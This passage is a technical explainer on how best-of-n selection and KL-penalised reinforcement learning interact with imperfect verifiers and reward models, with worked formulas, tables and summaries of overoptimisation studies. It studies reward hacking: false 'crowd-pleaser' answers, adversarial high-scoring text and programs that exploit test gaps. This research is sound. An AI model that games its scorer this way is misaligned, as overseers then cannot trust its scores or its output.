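This comes to 8% with one draw, 12% with two, 17% with five and 18% with ten, and further draws add almost nothing. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models as checkers, describes the same limit. With endless resampling, the accuracy of the accepted answer converges to the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

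When true answers are scarce, rejecting more false answers helps more than approving more true ones. In the example, approving every true answer would raise the share of approved answers that are true from 18% to only 22%, while halving the approval rate of false answers would raise it to 31%. To reach even odds, $h$ would have to be nine times $f$, because there are nine false answers for each true one.

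Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured how quickly such errors add up. A small language model answered 512 grade-school mathematics problems 32 times each, and 20.9% of the answers were correct. Choosing with a perfect checker gave a correct answer for 77.2% of the problems, which was every problem that had at least one among the 32. When Hou reversed one in ten of the checker's verdicts at random, the success rate fell to 53.1%, and with three in ten reversed it fell to 28.7%.

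If every problem had the same base rate of 20.9%, the formula would give about 70% and 38% in those two cases. The measured figures are lower because the base rate varies by problem. On a problem the model cannot solve, every approved answer is false, and very high base rates on easy problems can't offset this. Applying the formula to an average base rate therefore gives too high a figure.

Asking several raters can break the ties, but only if they make different mistakes. If three raters judged independently in the earlier example, a true answer would be eight times as likely as a false one to win all three approvals, and 47% of the unanimously approved answers would be true. But real judges tend to be fooled by the same answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* tested eight language-model judges on 500 competition mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least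 six of them. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one left the average ceiling at 72%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the ceiling rose from 57% to 64%.

### Why late successes are more often false

Suppose a system keeps sampling until an answer is approved. On a single question, an answer approved on the eighth attempt is as likely to be true as one approved on the first, because the draws are independent. Across many questions, it is less likely to be true, because seven rejections make it more likely that the question is hard and so has a low $p$.

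Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) modelled this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* with easy and hard programming tasks. They based their values on results from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model of that period. Its programs were correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which made up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard tasks. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

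With these values, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are false, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% on the third. The rate then levels off near 63%, the rate for hard tasks, because almost all the easy tasks have already been solved. The tests are equally strict on every attempt, so the rise comes only from the changing mix of tasks.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction with human markers in *Mining or Synthesis?*. The language model Qwen3-8B answered each mathematics problem up to eight times, and a program accepted each response whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected response. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then re-marked 100 accepted responses from each group without knowing which group each came from.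 Two language models re-marked 1,000 from each group.

| Attempts needed | Judged false by mathematicians | Judged false by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Judged false by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The rise from 28% to 49% is unlikely to be due to sampling error, though the rise from 28% to 35% could be. Only one person marked each response, so the study can't show how often the mathematicians would have disagreed.

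All three markers show the same trend, but the language models found far fewer errors. The human figures are probably closer to the truth, since models are poor at noticing small numerical mistakes. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that three model judges accepted between 34% and 71% of planted wrong final answers that were within 1% of the correct value.

In the re-marking study, the program had already matched every final answer to the reference, so most of the solutions marked "false" must be faulty derivations that happened to end in the expected answer, or cases where the reference was wrong or incomplete. The result therefore shows that hard problems bring in more unsound solutions, not that half of the late final answers were wrong.

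Rao and colleagues also prove that the expected share of false successes rises with the number of attempts. The proof assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer and accepts wrong answers at the same rate on every problem. Real checkers can accept wrong answers more often on some problems than on others, which could strengthen or weaken the trend.

Another experiment by the same researchers shows that taking more samples makes a model more likely to produce an answer that the checker wrongly accepts. They replaced the reference answer with "0" for 20% of the problems in a training set, so the checker would normally accept only a wrong answer to those problems. The model produced an answer matching a corrupted reference in 4.3% of cases with two samples per problem, and in 28.1% with 16.

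### Do weak models fool the tests more often?

Stroebl and colleagues also compared strong and weak models by running programs that had passed a basic set of tests through a much larger set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were false. As a result, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, even with unlimited resampling. The researchers suggested that weak models write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests, perhaps because they understand the tasks less well.

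A later analysis of the same programs, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, points to a simpler explanation. It found that wrong programs from weak models pass the basic tests less often. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, with a very consistent trend across 17 models. The two studies seem to conflict because they use "false positive rate" for different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while the later study measured the share of wrong programs that pass.

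The base rate reconciles them. Suppose 5% of the weak model's programs are correct and 85% of the strong model's are, and that every correct program passes. With the pass rates above, 22% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The weak model's wrong programs are much less convincing, but there are so many of them that they make up a larger share of what passes.

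Difficulty doesn't fully explain the 2024 data. With more attempts, the share of false successes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference.

### Are false answers really more numerous?

On many questions with short answers, the correct answer is the most common one. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models answered the same 150 questions 16 times each, and the most frequent answer was correct in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of those cases, no method of choosing among the existing answers could have found the correct one.

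The correct answer can be the most common one even when most samples are wrong. For Hou's small model, the most common answer was correct on 45.5% of problems, although only 20.9% of all samples were correct. If at least half the samples had been correct on each of those problems, at least 22.7% of all samples would have been correct. So on some of those problems, most samples were wrong but were split among different answers.

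Counting distinct answers makes false answers look more common, because a question may have one correct answer and many wrong ones. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to a model eight times, changing the order of the options. The number of questions the model had missed at least once rose from 840 to 1,079, while the number of distinct wrong answers nearly doubled, from 840 to 1,676. Most of the new wrong answers were to questions it had already missed.

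The base rate $p$ counts samples, which is the right measure for selection if each sample gets its own approval score, as when raters react to the wording of an explanation. But if the score depends only on the final answer, repeating an answer doesn't give it another chance at a high score.

If distinct false answers outnumber true ones, the most-approved answer may often be false even when the correct answer is the most common. Suppose half of the samples give the one correct answer and the rest are spread evenly over 50 wrong answers. With enough samples, all 51 answers appear. If their scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct answer's mean is 0.3 higher, the correct answer scores highest on only about 4% of such questions. A majority vote would almost always choose it. Real approval scores probably depend on both the answer and its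 wording, so the effective number of false competitors lies somewhere between the number of distinct false answers and the number of false samples.

On the hardest questions, false answers are more numerous by either count. In the data that *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* examined, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older and fairly small model, almost never solved 44 of 128 competition mathematics problems. Thousands of attempts per problem produced at least one correct answer for 98% of all 128, but the most frequent answer was correct for only about 43%. If one sample in a thousand is correct, a high score must be 999 times as likely for a true answer as for a false one to give an answer with that score an even chance of being true. With normal scores and a truth edge of 0.3, a score reaches that ratio only at 23 standard deviations above the average for false answers.

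## What does a KL penalty in reinforcement learning change?

The KL penalty controls how strongly reinforcement learning selects, as the number of draws does in best-of-n. It also changes which answers selection favours, because the size of the scores matters as well as their order, whereas best-of-n uses only the order.

### The distribution that training aims at

For one question, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and let $s(y)$ be that answer's approval score. The trainer looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

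$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,s(y)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

At the best solution, shifting a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The value of a little more probability on answer $y$ is $s(y)-\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)$, so this has to be equal for all answers. The log-ratio of new to old probability is therefore $\lambda s(y)$ plus a constant, which gives

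$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation using a Lagrange multiplier. Physicists call the result the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. It exists only if $Z$, the original model's average of $e^{\lambda s}$, is finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that $Z$ is always finite when there are finitely many answers or the scores have an upper limit.

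The three-answer example from the first section shows how this differs from best-of-n. The scores there were 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Best-of-four | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Exponential weighting, $\lambda=2$ | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Both methods make C about four times as likely. Best-of-four also moves a lot of probability from A to B, because B ranks higher. Exponential weighting moves very little from A to B, because B's lead over A is only 0.148. It therefore raises C's probability by about as much as best-of-four does, but with 0.14 nats of divergence instead of 0.4.

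Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, since the constant cancels in $Z$. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten. A value of $\lambda$ therefore means little without the scale of the scores, so comparisons between methods use the KL divergence, measured in nats.

### When does the share of true answers rise?

Let $M_T$ be the average of $e^{\lambda s}$ among the original model's true answers and $M_F$ the same average among its false ones. After ideal training, the share of true answers is

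$$\frac{p\,M_T}{p\,M_T+(1-p)\,M_F}.$$

Training multiplies the odds that an answer is true by $M_T/M_F$. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. Training raises the share of answers with the trait exactly when their average of $e^{\lambda s}$ is larger than the average for answers without it.

When $\lambda$ is small, $e^{\lambda s}$ is close to $1+\lambda s$, and the true share changes by about $\lambda\,p(1-p)\,\Delta$. The mean gap $\Delta$ is therefore the right measure for weak reinforcement learning, though it is an unreliable guide to best-of-n. Going from one draw to two in best-of-n changes the true share by $p(1-p)(2w-1)$, which has almost the same form but uses the win rate $w$ instead of the mean gap.

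Selection and reinforcement learning can have opposite effects on the share of true answers. In an earlier example, every false answer scored 0, nine in ten true answers scored 0.5 and the rest scored −6. Drawing a second answer and keeping the higher-scoring one makes a true result more likely, because most true answers outscore every false one. Weak reinforcement learning makes true answers slightly rarer, because their mean score is −0.15, below the false answers' 0. This lasts only until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.09, after which the very low scores have lost most of their influence.

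The factor $p(1-p)$ also matters when a developer averages over questions. Suppose, as before, that true answers lead by 0.5 on seven questions in ten and trail by 0.5 on the other three. If the model already gets the seven right 98% of the time and the three right only half the time, weak training lowers the overall share of true answers, because the small gain on the seven doesn't make up for the larger loss on the three.

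As $\lambda$ grows, $e^{\lambda s}$ gives more and more weight to the highest scores, and the tails can reverse the direction. The earlier example with false crowd-pleasers shows this. Half the answers were true and scored 1, while 99% of the false ones scored 0 and 1% scored 3. The true share is then

$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+0.99+0.01\,e^{3\lambda}}.$$

It peaks at 71% when $\lambda$ is 1.3, falls back to 50% at 2.25, and drops to 20% at 3. At the peak, the crowd-pleasers make up almost 10% of answers, up from 0.5%. Shapira and colleagues use an example of the same form to prove that the direction can reverse.

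With best-of-n, the true share in this example peaked at 96%, however large the crowd-pleasers' lead in score. With reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, a large lead is very dangerous, but a small one is nearly harmless. If the crowd-pleasers scored 1.01 instead of 3, the true share would peak at about 99% and wouldn't fall back to half until $\lambda$ reached roughly 460.

### Normal scores

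If a group's scores are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $e^{\lambda s}$ is $e^{\lambda\mu+\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. The log-odds of truth after ideal training are therefore

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\lambda\Delta+\frac{\lambda^2(\sigma_T^2-\sigma_F^2)}{2}.$$

As in best-of-n, the effect of true answers' higher average score grows in proportion to the strength of selection, while the effect of the difference in spread grows with the square of that strength. The weighting raises each group's mean score by $\lambda\sigma^2$ without changing its spread, so the mean rises faster in the group whose scores vary more. The next table uses the familiar case with $p=0.5$, $\Delta=0.3$, $\sigma_T=1$ and $\sigma_F=1.2$.

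| $\lambda$ | KL divergence (nats) | Truth edge among the trained model's answers | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.28 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 1 | 0.61 | −0.14 | 52% |
| 1.36 | 1.13 | −0.30 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | −0.58 | 43% |
| 3 | 6.1 | −1.02 | 25% |

The share of true answers peaks at the point where the trained model's true answers no longer score higher, on average, than its false ones. This holds even if scores aren't normally distributed. A lemma in the proofs by Shapira and colleagues implies that, at any $\lambda$, the true share is rising if the trained model's true answers have a higher mean score than its false ones, and falling if they have a lower one. The difference in mean scores under the original model determines only whether the share rises or falls at first.

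With normal scores, the share of true answers peaks at $\lambda=\Delta/(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_T^2)$ and returns to its starting value at exactly twice that $\lambda$. Neither value of $\lambda$ depends on the base rate. If the false answers' standard deviation were 1.05 instead of 1.2, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 0.28 nats to 4.5 nats, and the share at the peak would rise to 61%.

With equal spreads there is no turning point, but a low base rate still makes progress slow. If one answer in ten is true initially, both spreads are 1 and the edge is 0.3, true answers become as common as false ones only when $\lambda$ reaches 7.3, where the KL divergence is about 27 nats. Best-of-n needed around $10^{13}$ draws to reach the same point, with a KL divergence of about 29 nats.

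### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning at equal KL

The best-of-n bound on KL divergence, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, is exact when scores are continuous and no two answers tie, so the two methods can be compared at the same divergence. The comparison again assumes that scores vary more among false answers than among true ones.

| Draws ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | Share true, best-of-n | Share true, exponential weighting |
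|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 54% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 54% | 52% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 53% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 51% | 47% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 45% | 40% |
| 512 | 5.24 | 33% | 29% |

At a divergence of 1.20 nats, best-of-eight still returns 53% true answers, while reinforcement learning has already lost its whole gain. Best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as before, but the exponential weighting in reinforcement learning has no such limit. At this divergence, it makes an answer with a score of 4 about 67 times as likely, compared with 8 times for best-of-eight. It therefore favors the highest-scoring answers more strongly, and most of those are false in this example.

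Drawing more from the extreme high end of approval helps when answers there are more likely to be true. If the spreads are swapped so that approval varies more among true answers, best-of-eight returns 66% true answers and exponential weighting returns 69% at the same divergence.

These results bear on an argument in the comments on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* (2022), an AI Alignment Forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback. The commenter davidad argued that filtering samples preserves the correlation between looking right and being right, while reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break it. Buck replied that training with a KL penalty only reweights the original distribution. In Buck's view, which method does more damage at a given score depends on how score and quality vary together. The two normal cases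 support Buck when training is ideal, but davidad's worry has more force when it is not.

The two methods converge in one limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) considers long answers whose score is an average over their parts, and lets the number of draws grow exponentially with length. If $\lambda$ is set to match the number of draws, the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by the length, shrinks to zero as the answers get longer. A developer who draws eight or even 512 answers of several hundred words is far from that limit.

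### What the penalty can and can't do

For each answer, the penalty depends only on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If a true answer and a false answer started out equally likely and have the same score, ideal training gives them the same new probability. A larger $\beta$ stops selection earlier on the curve but leaves the curve's shape unchanged. The scores determine whether stopping earlier helps. In the table of normal scores, stopping earlier helps beyond $\lambda=0.68$. With equal spreads, a stronger penalty only keeps the share of true answers lower.

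A strong penalty does preserve what the original model knew. If 99% of its answers to a question are true, the same unequal spreads leave 97% true at $\lambda=3$, whereas a model that started at 50% drops to 25%. The penalty also preserves the original model's misconceptions, and a large enough $\lambda$ overrides both. At $\lambda=6$, the model that started at 99% would be right only 18% of the time.

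The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a way to keep the model near the reward model's training text. This helps if the reward model's scores get less accurate as the text gets less like that training text. It doesn't help with errors the reward model already makes on ordinary answers, such as giving high scores to confident mistakes.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

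The penalty can also fail to limit the score at all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed scores, whose chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, but normal and Laplace distributions are not. If the original model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the original, some new model reaches the target while staying within the limit.

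The proof builds such a model. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers that score above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of those answers scores at least $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. When $t$ is large, the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score}>t)}.$$

For heavy tails the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. With $c=10$ and $t=10{,}000$, one answer in a thousand now scores above 10,000, which raises the average score by at least 10 with a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats, and raising $t$ wouldn't reduce it.

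Since 999 answers in a thousand come from almost the same distribution as before, the share of true answers can't have moved by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The trainer sees a very large gain in approval and a tiny divergence, but the model is hardly more truthful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

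With truly heavy tails, $Z$ is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so the ideal distribution doesn't exist. Real models choose from a finite set of answers of limited length, but a single extreme score can have much the same effect. In the 2022 discussion, the commenter LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Choosing at random among sentences that score above 99 picks the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. Under exponential weighting, if all the sentences start out equally likely, the adversarial sentence makes up half of the output when $\lambda$ is only 0.00014, while the average score of the ordinary sentences has risen only from 50 to 50.1. Any $\lambda$ large enough to improve ordinary output noticeably produces the adversarial sentence almost every time.

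### Light tails help only if errors are independent of truth

Conversely, Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. If the score is quality plus an independent, light-tailed error, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

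The weight $e^{\lambda(v+x)}$ on an answer with quality $v$ and error $x$ is the product of $e^{\lambda v}$ and $e^{\lambda x}$. Because error is independent of quality, $e^{\lambda x}$ has the same average at every level of quality, and that average cancels. The log-odds of a true answer are therefore $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\lambda\Delta$ for any error distribution with a finite $Z$, so the share of true answers rises steadily with $\lambda$.

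The tail of the error distribution still determines how large $\lambda$ can get. For Laplace errors with a standard deviation of 1, $Z$ is finite only while $\lambda$ is below 1.41, so an edge of 0.3 can multiply the odds of truth by at most 1.53, the same limit as for best-of-n. With an error distribution like LawrenceC's, a few answers with extreme scores get most of the probability while $\lambda$ is still close to zero, so the odds of truth barely rise.

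Without independence, light tails give no protection, as the normal example with unequal spreads shows. Kwa and colleagues give another counterexample, in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers in that range. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the answers above it tends to 1, the top of the range, and not to 0 as the paper states. The counterexample still works because quality stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit.

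To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They used Starling 7B-alpha, a mid-sized reward model, to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify but showed no clear sign of heavy tails. The researchers then searched for the token sequences that Starling would rate highest. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02.

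This is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both models are small and old by current standards. The researchers also point out that training against reward models lowers quality in experiments, even though the tails look light. They attribute this to errors that depend on quality, and expect independence to fail in practice.

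### A limit on the score is not a limit on falsehood

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies scores whose chance of exceeding $t$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$, up to a constant factor. Normal tails correspond to $\theta=2$ and exponential tails to $\theta=1$, while $\theta<1$ allows heavy tails. The paper shows that with heavy tails, limiting KL divergence does not limit the average score, but the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$.

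The reason is again that best-of-n limits how much likelier any answer can become. In the heavy-tailed construction with $t=10{,}000$, the extreme answers became a billion times as likely as before. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's answers, and these answers are too rare to affect the average much. Best-of-n would need at least a billion draws to raise any probability that far. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue for a penalty that weights large ratios more heavily.

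Their bounds apply to the approval score and don't distinguish true answers from false ones. Best-of-n can choose badly even when the score stays bounded, as it does with many draws in the crowd-pleaser example, where no answer scores above 3.

### How real training departs from the ideal

Trainers approach the ideal distribution in small steps, using algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and stop when time or money runs out. This leaves the model short of the best possible value of the trainer's objective. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the shortfall equals $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from the ideal distribution.

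When $\beta$ is small, a small shortfall in the objective can therefore leave a large difference in the share of true answers. In the normal example with $\lambda=3$, ideal training gives 25% true answers. A model that falls short by 0.05 points, less than 3% of the total improvement in the objective, can be 0.15 nats away from the ideal, which is enough for its share of true answers to be anywhere from 5% to 51%. The formulas show which direction the objective pulls, but they don't reliably predict the result of a particular training run.

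#### Learning shared across questions

The ideal solution treats every question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them. If a confident tone raises approval on most questions, training may teach the model to use that tone everywhere, including on questions where confident answers are mostly wrong.

Sam Marks, another commenter in the 2022 discussion, described a toy model of how shared machinery can make output less true. One component produces material that is both true and persuasive, a second produces true material that has no effect on persuasion, and a third produces persuasive material that adds no truth. The model mixes them with weights that sum to one, and training can change only the weights.

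Suppose the first and third components each start with half the weight. At full weight, they would contribute average persuasiveness of 1 and 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the most persuasive of eight samples doubles the average truth score from 0.5 to 1.0, because persuasive samples tend to have a strong contribution from the first component. Training on persuasiveness without a KL penalty puts all the weight on the third component, because its average is slightly higher. This raises average persuasiveness only from 1.05 to 1.1 and reduces truth to zero.

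The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that this happens because the toy model can't produce the distribution that filtering produces, and argued that with a KL penalty, such a limit on what the model can represent is the only source of the mismatch. Marks agreed that the model wasn't flexible enough to reach the ideal distribution, but doubted that the example explains much of the overoptimisation seen in practice, since best-of-n shows overoptimisation too. No one in the discussion knew how far a real language model's abilities compete in this way. But the example shows how davidad's worry could come true, because changing the weights can remove the correlation between truth and persuasion, whereas filtering uses the correlation without changing it.

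#### Repeated rounds

A trainer may also restart the penalty, measuring divergence from the latest model instead of the original. In the ideal case, each round multiplies every answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, so $k$ rounds at strength $\lambda$ equal one round at strength $k\lambda$. In the normal example, one round at $\lambda=0.68$ raises the share of true answers to 52.6%, the highest possible. A second round at the same strength brings the share back to 50%, and after four rounds it is 31%.

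In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared resets of this kind with a single run at a lower $\beta$. The two should be equivalent in theory, but the resets produced higher true quality. They think that resets lead training to flatter regions, where small changes to the model barely alter its score, and that reward models are more accurate there. Their theoretical argument assumes continuous actions instead of text, so the evidence for this explanation in language models is mainly experimental.

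Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers have recently dropped the KL penalty when a fixed rule checks the answers, but warn that doing this with a learned reward model invites overoptimisation. Without a penalty, the only objective is to produce the highest-scoring answers. How far the model moves from its starting point then depends on the learning algorithm and on when the trainer stops.

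#### Answers that sampling would never find

The exponential formula includes every possible answer, however rare, but a training run can learn only from answers it samples. If LawrenceC's adversarial sentence comes up once in a million draws, a run that samples a thousand answers to that question has about a 0.1% chance of drawing it, so the disaster the formula predicts probably won't happen.

But training can also reach rare answers in stages. Suppose an answer combines three unusual features, each found independently in one answer in 10,000. The original model would produce the combination about once in a trillion draws, so best-of-n would practically never return it. If each feature raises approval by itself, training can make them common one at a time, and the combination then starts to appear in ordinary samples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the same general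 point, that changing the weights can make a model produce behaviour that was extremely unlikely under the original model, though never at a probability of exactly zero.

Best-of-n would need about 30 trillion draws to move 30 nats from the original model. A developer who wants to know how often high-scoring answers are true can sample a large pool of answers from the original model and check which are true, but almost none of them will resemble the answers of a model trained to move this far.

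## Do wrong answers dominate the top scores of real reward models?

Researchers saw that picking the highest-scoring answer could lower accuracy well before they had a theory of why. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that later studies still use. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the mark. For each new problem, they drew many solutions and returned the one with the highest verifier score. With models of 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem, then started to fall. They suggested that the larger searches were finding wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

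The verifier was trained on whether answers were correct, so raters' taste for confidence or polish can't explain the fall. Imperfect learning alone can make a model's highest scores unreliable.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in more detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label about 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they selected answers by one of the smaller models' scores and recorded the gold model's scores for the selected answers.

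As selection got stronger, the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the change in gold score was close to

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning,}$$

where the researchers fitted the constants $a$ and $b$ separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and is back where it started at twice that $d$, or four times the KL divergence. So if the peak came at 2 nats (about 19 draws), the whole gain would be gone at 8 nats (about 8,100 draws). In reinforcement learning, losing the whole gain takes 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

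They also pointed out that independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, so the real errors must depend on the answer or have some other distribution.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to ruin it. This seems to conflict with the calculations for ideal training, in which reinforcement learning did more damage than best-of-n at the same KL divergence when false answers varied more. They note that a model can drift from its starting point in ways that don't affect the score, which adds divergence without adding selection. That probably explains the difference, and it makes KL divergence a poor common scale for comparing the two methods in practice.

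In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\ln M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the KL divergence. Selection beyond about $\ln M$ nats therefore brings no further gain. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows like $\ln n$, the bounds they prove imply that a developer who quadruples the data can usefully draw between two and four times as many answers. The formula levels off but never falls, so it describes how much selection the data can support but not how much harm further selection does.

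The gold score in both studies is a prediction of what people prefer. An answer can have a lower gold score and still be true, so these curves show overoptimisation of approval, but not whether false answers dominate the top scores. To test that, researchers need questions with checkable answers.

### Ten thousand answers to each problem

The largest test of this kind comes from Yano and colleagues. They used a public collection of answers by various language models to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. They scored all the answers with six public reward models that ranked high on a leaderboard, then simulated best-of-n by repeatedly drawing $n$ answers from each pair's set.

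The table shows the scores for answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to competition problems from the MATH collection. The last column gives the value of $n^*$ calculated from these figures with the crossover formula. Because the inputs are rounded, only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

| Reward model | Mean, true | Mean, false | Variance, true | Variance, false | Crossover $n^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
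| RAMO-Llama3.1-8B | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | about 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.87 | 1.8 | about 13 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | about 70 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | tens of thousands |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | about a million |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | none |

True answers have the higher mean score under all six reward models, and false answers have the larger variance under five. Yano and colleagues report the same statistics for two other sets of answers, one to GSM8K problems and the other written by an older model, Pythia-12B, for MATH problems. Across all 18 combinations of reward model and answer set, true answers always have the higher mean, and false answers have the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model on MATH.

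Most individual problems follow the same pattern. True answers had the higher mean score in 89% of problems. In 71%, true answers had the higher mean but false answers had the larger variance, and in another 10%, false answers had both the higher mean and the larger variance. If scores were normally distributed, false answers would therefore take the top score in about 80% of problems once enough answers were sampled.

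But accuracy doesn't collapse. Yano and colleagues report average accuracy for four of the reward models, over all problems and over a subset where extra sampling eventually did harm.

| Reward model | All, $n=32$ | All, $n=8{,}192$ | Subset, $n=32$ | Subset, $n=256$ | Subset, $n=8{,}192$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
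| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% |

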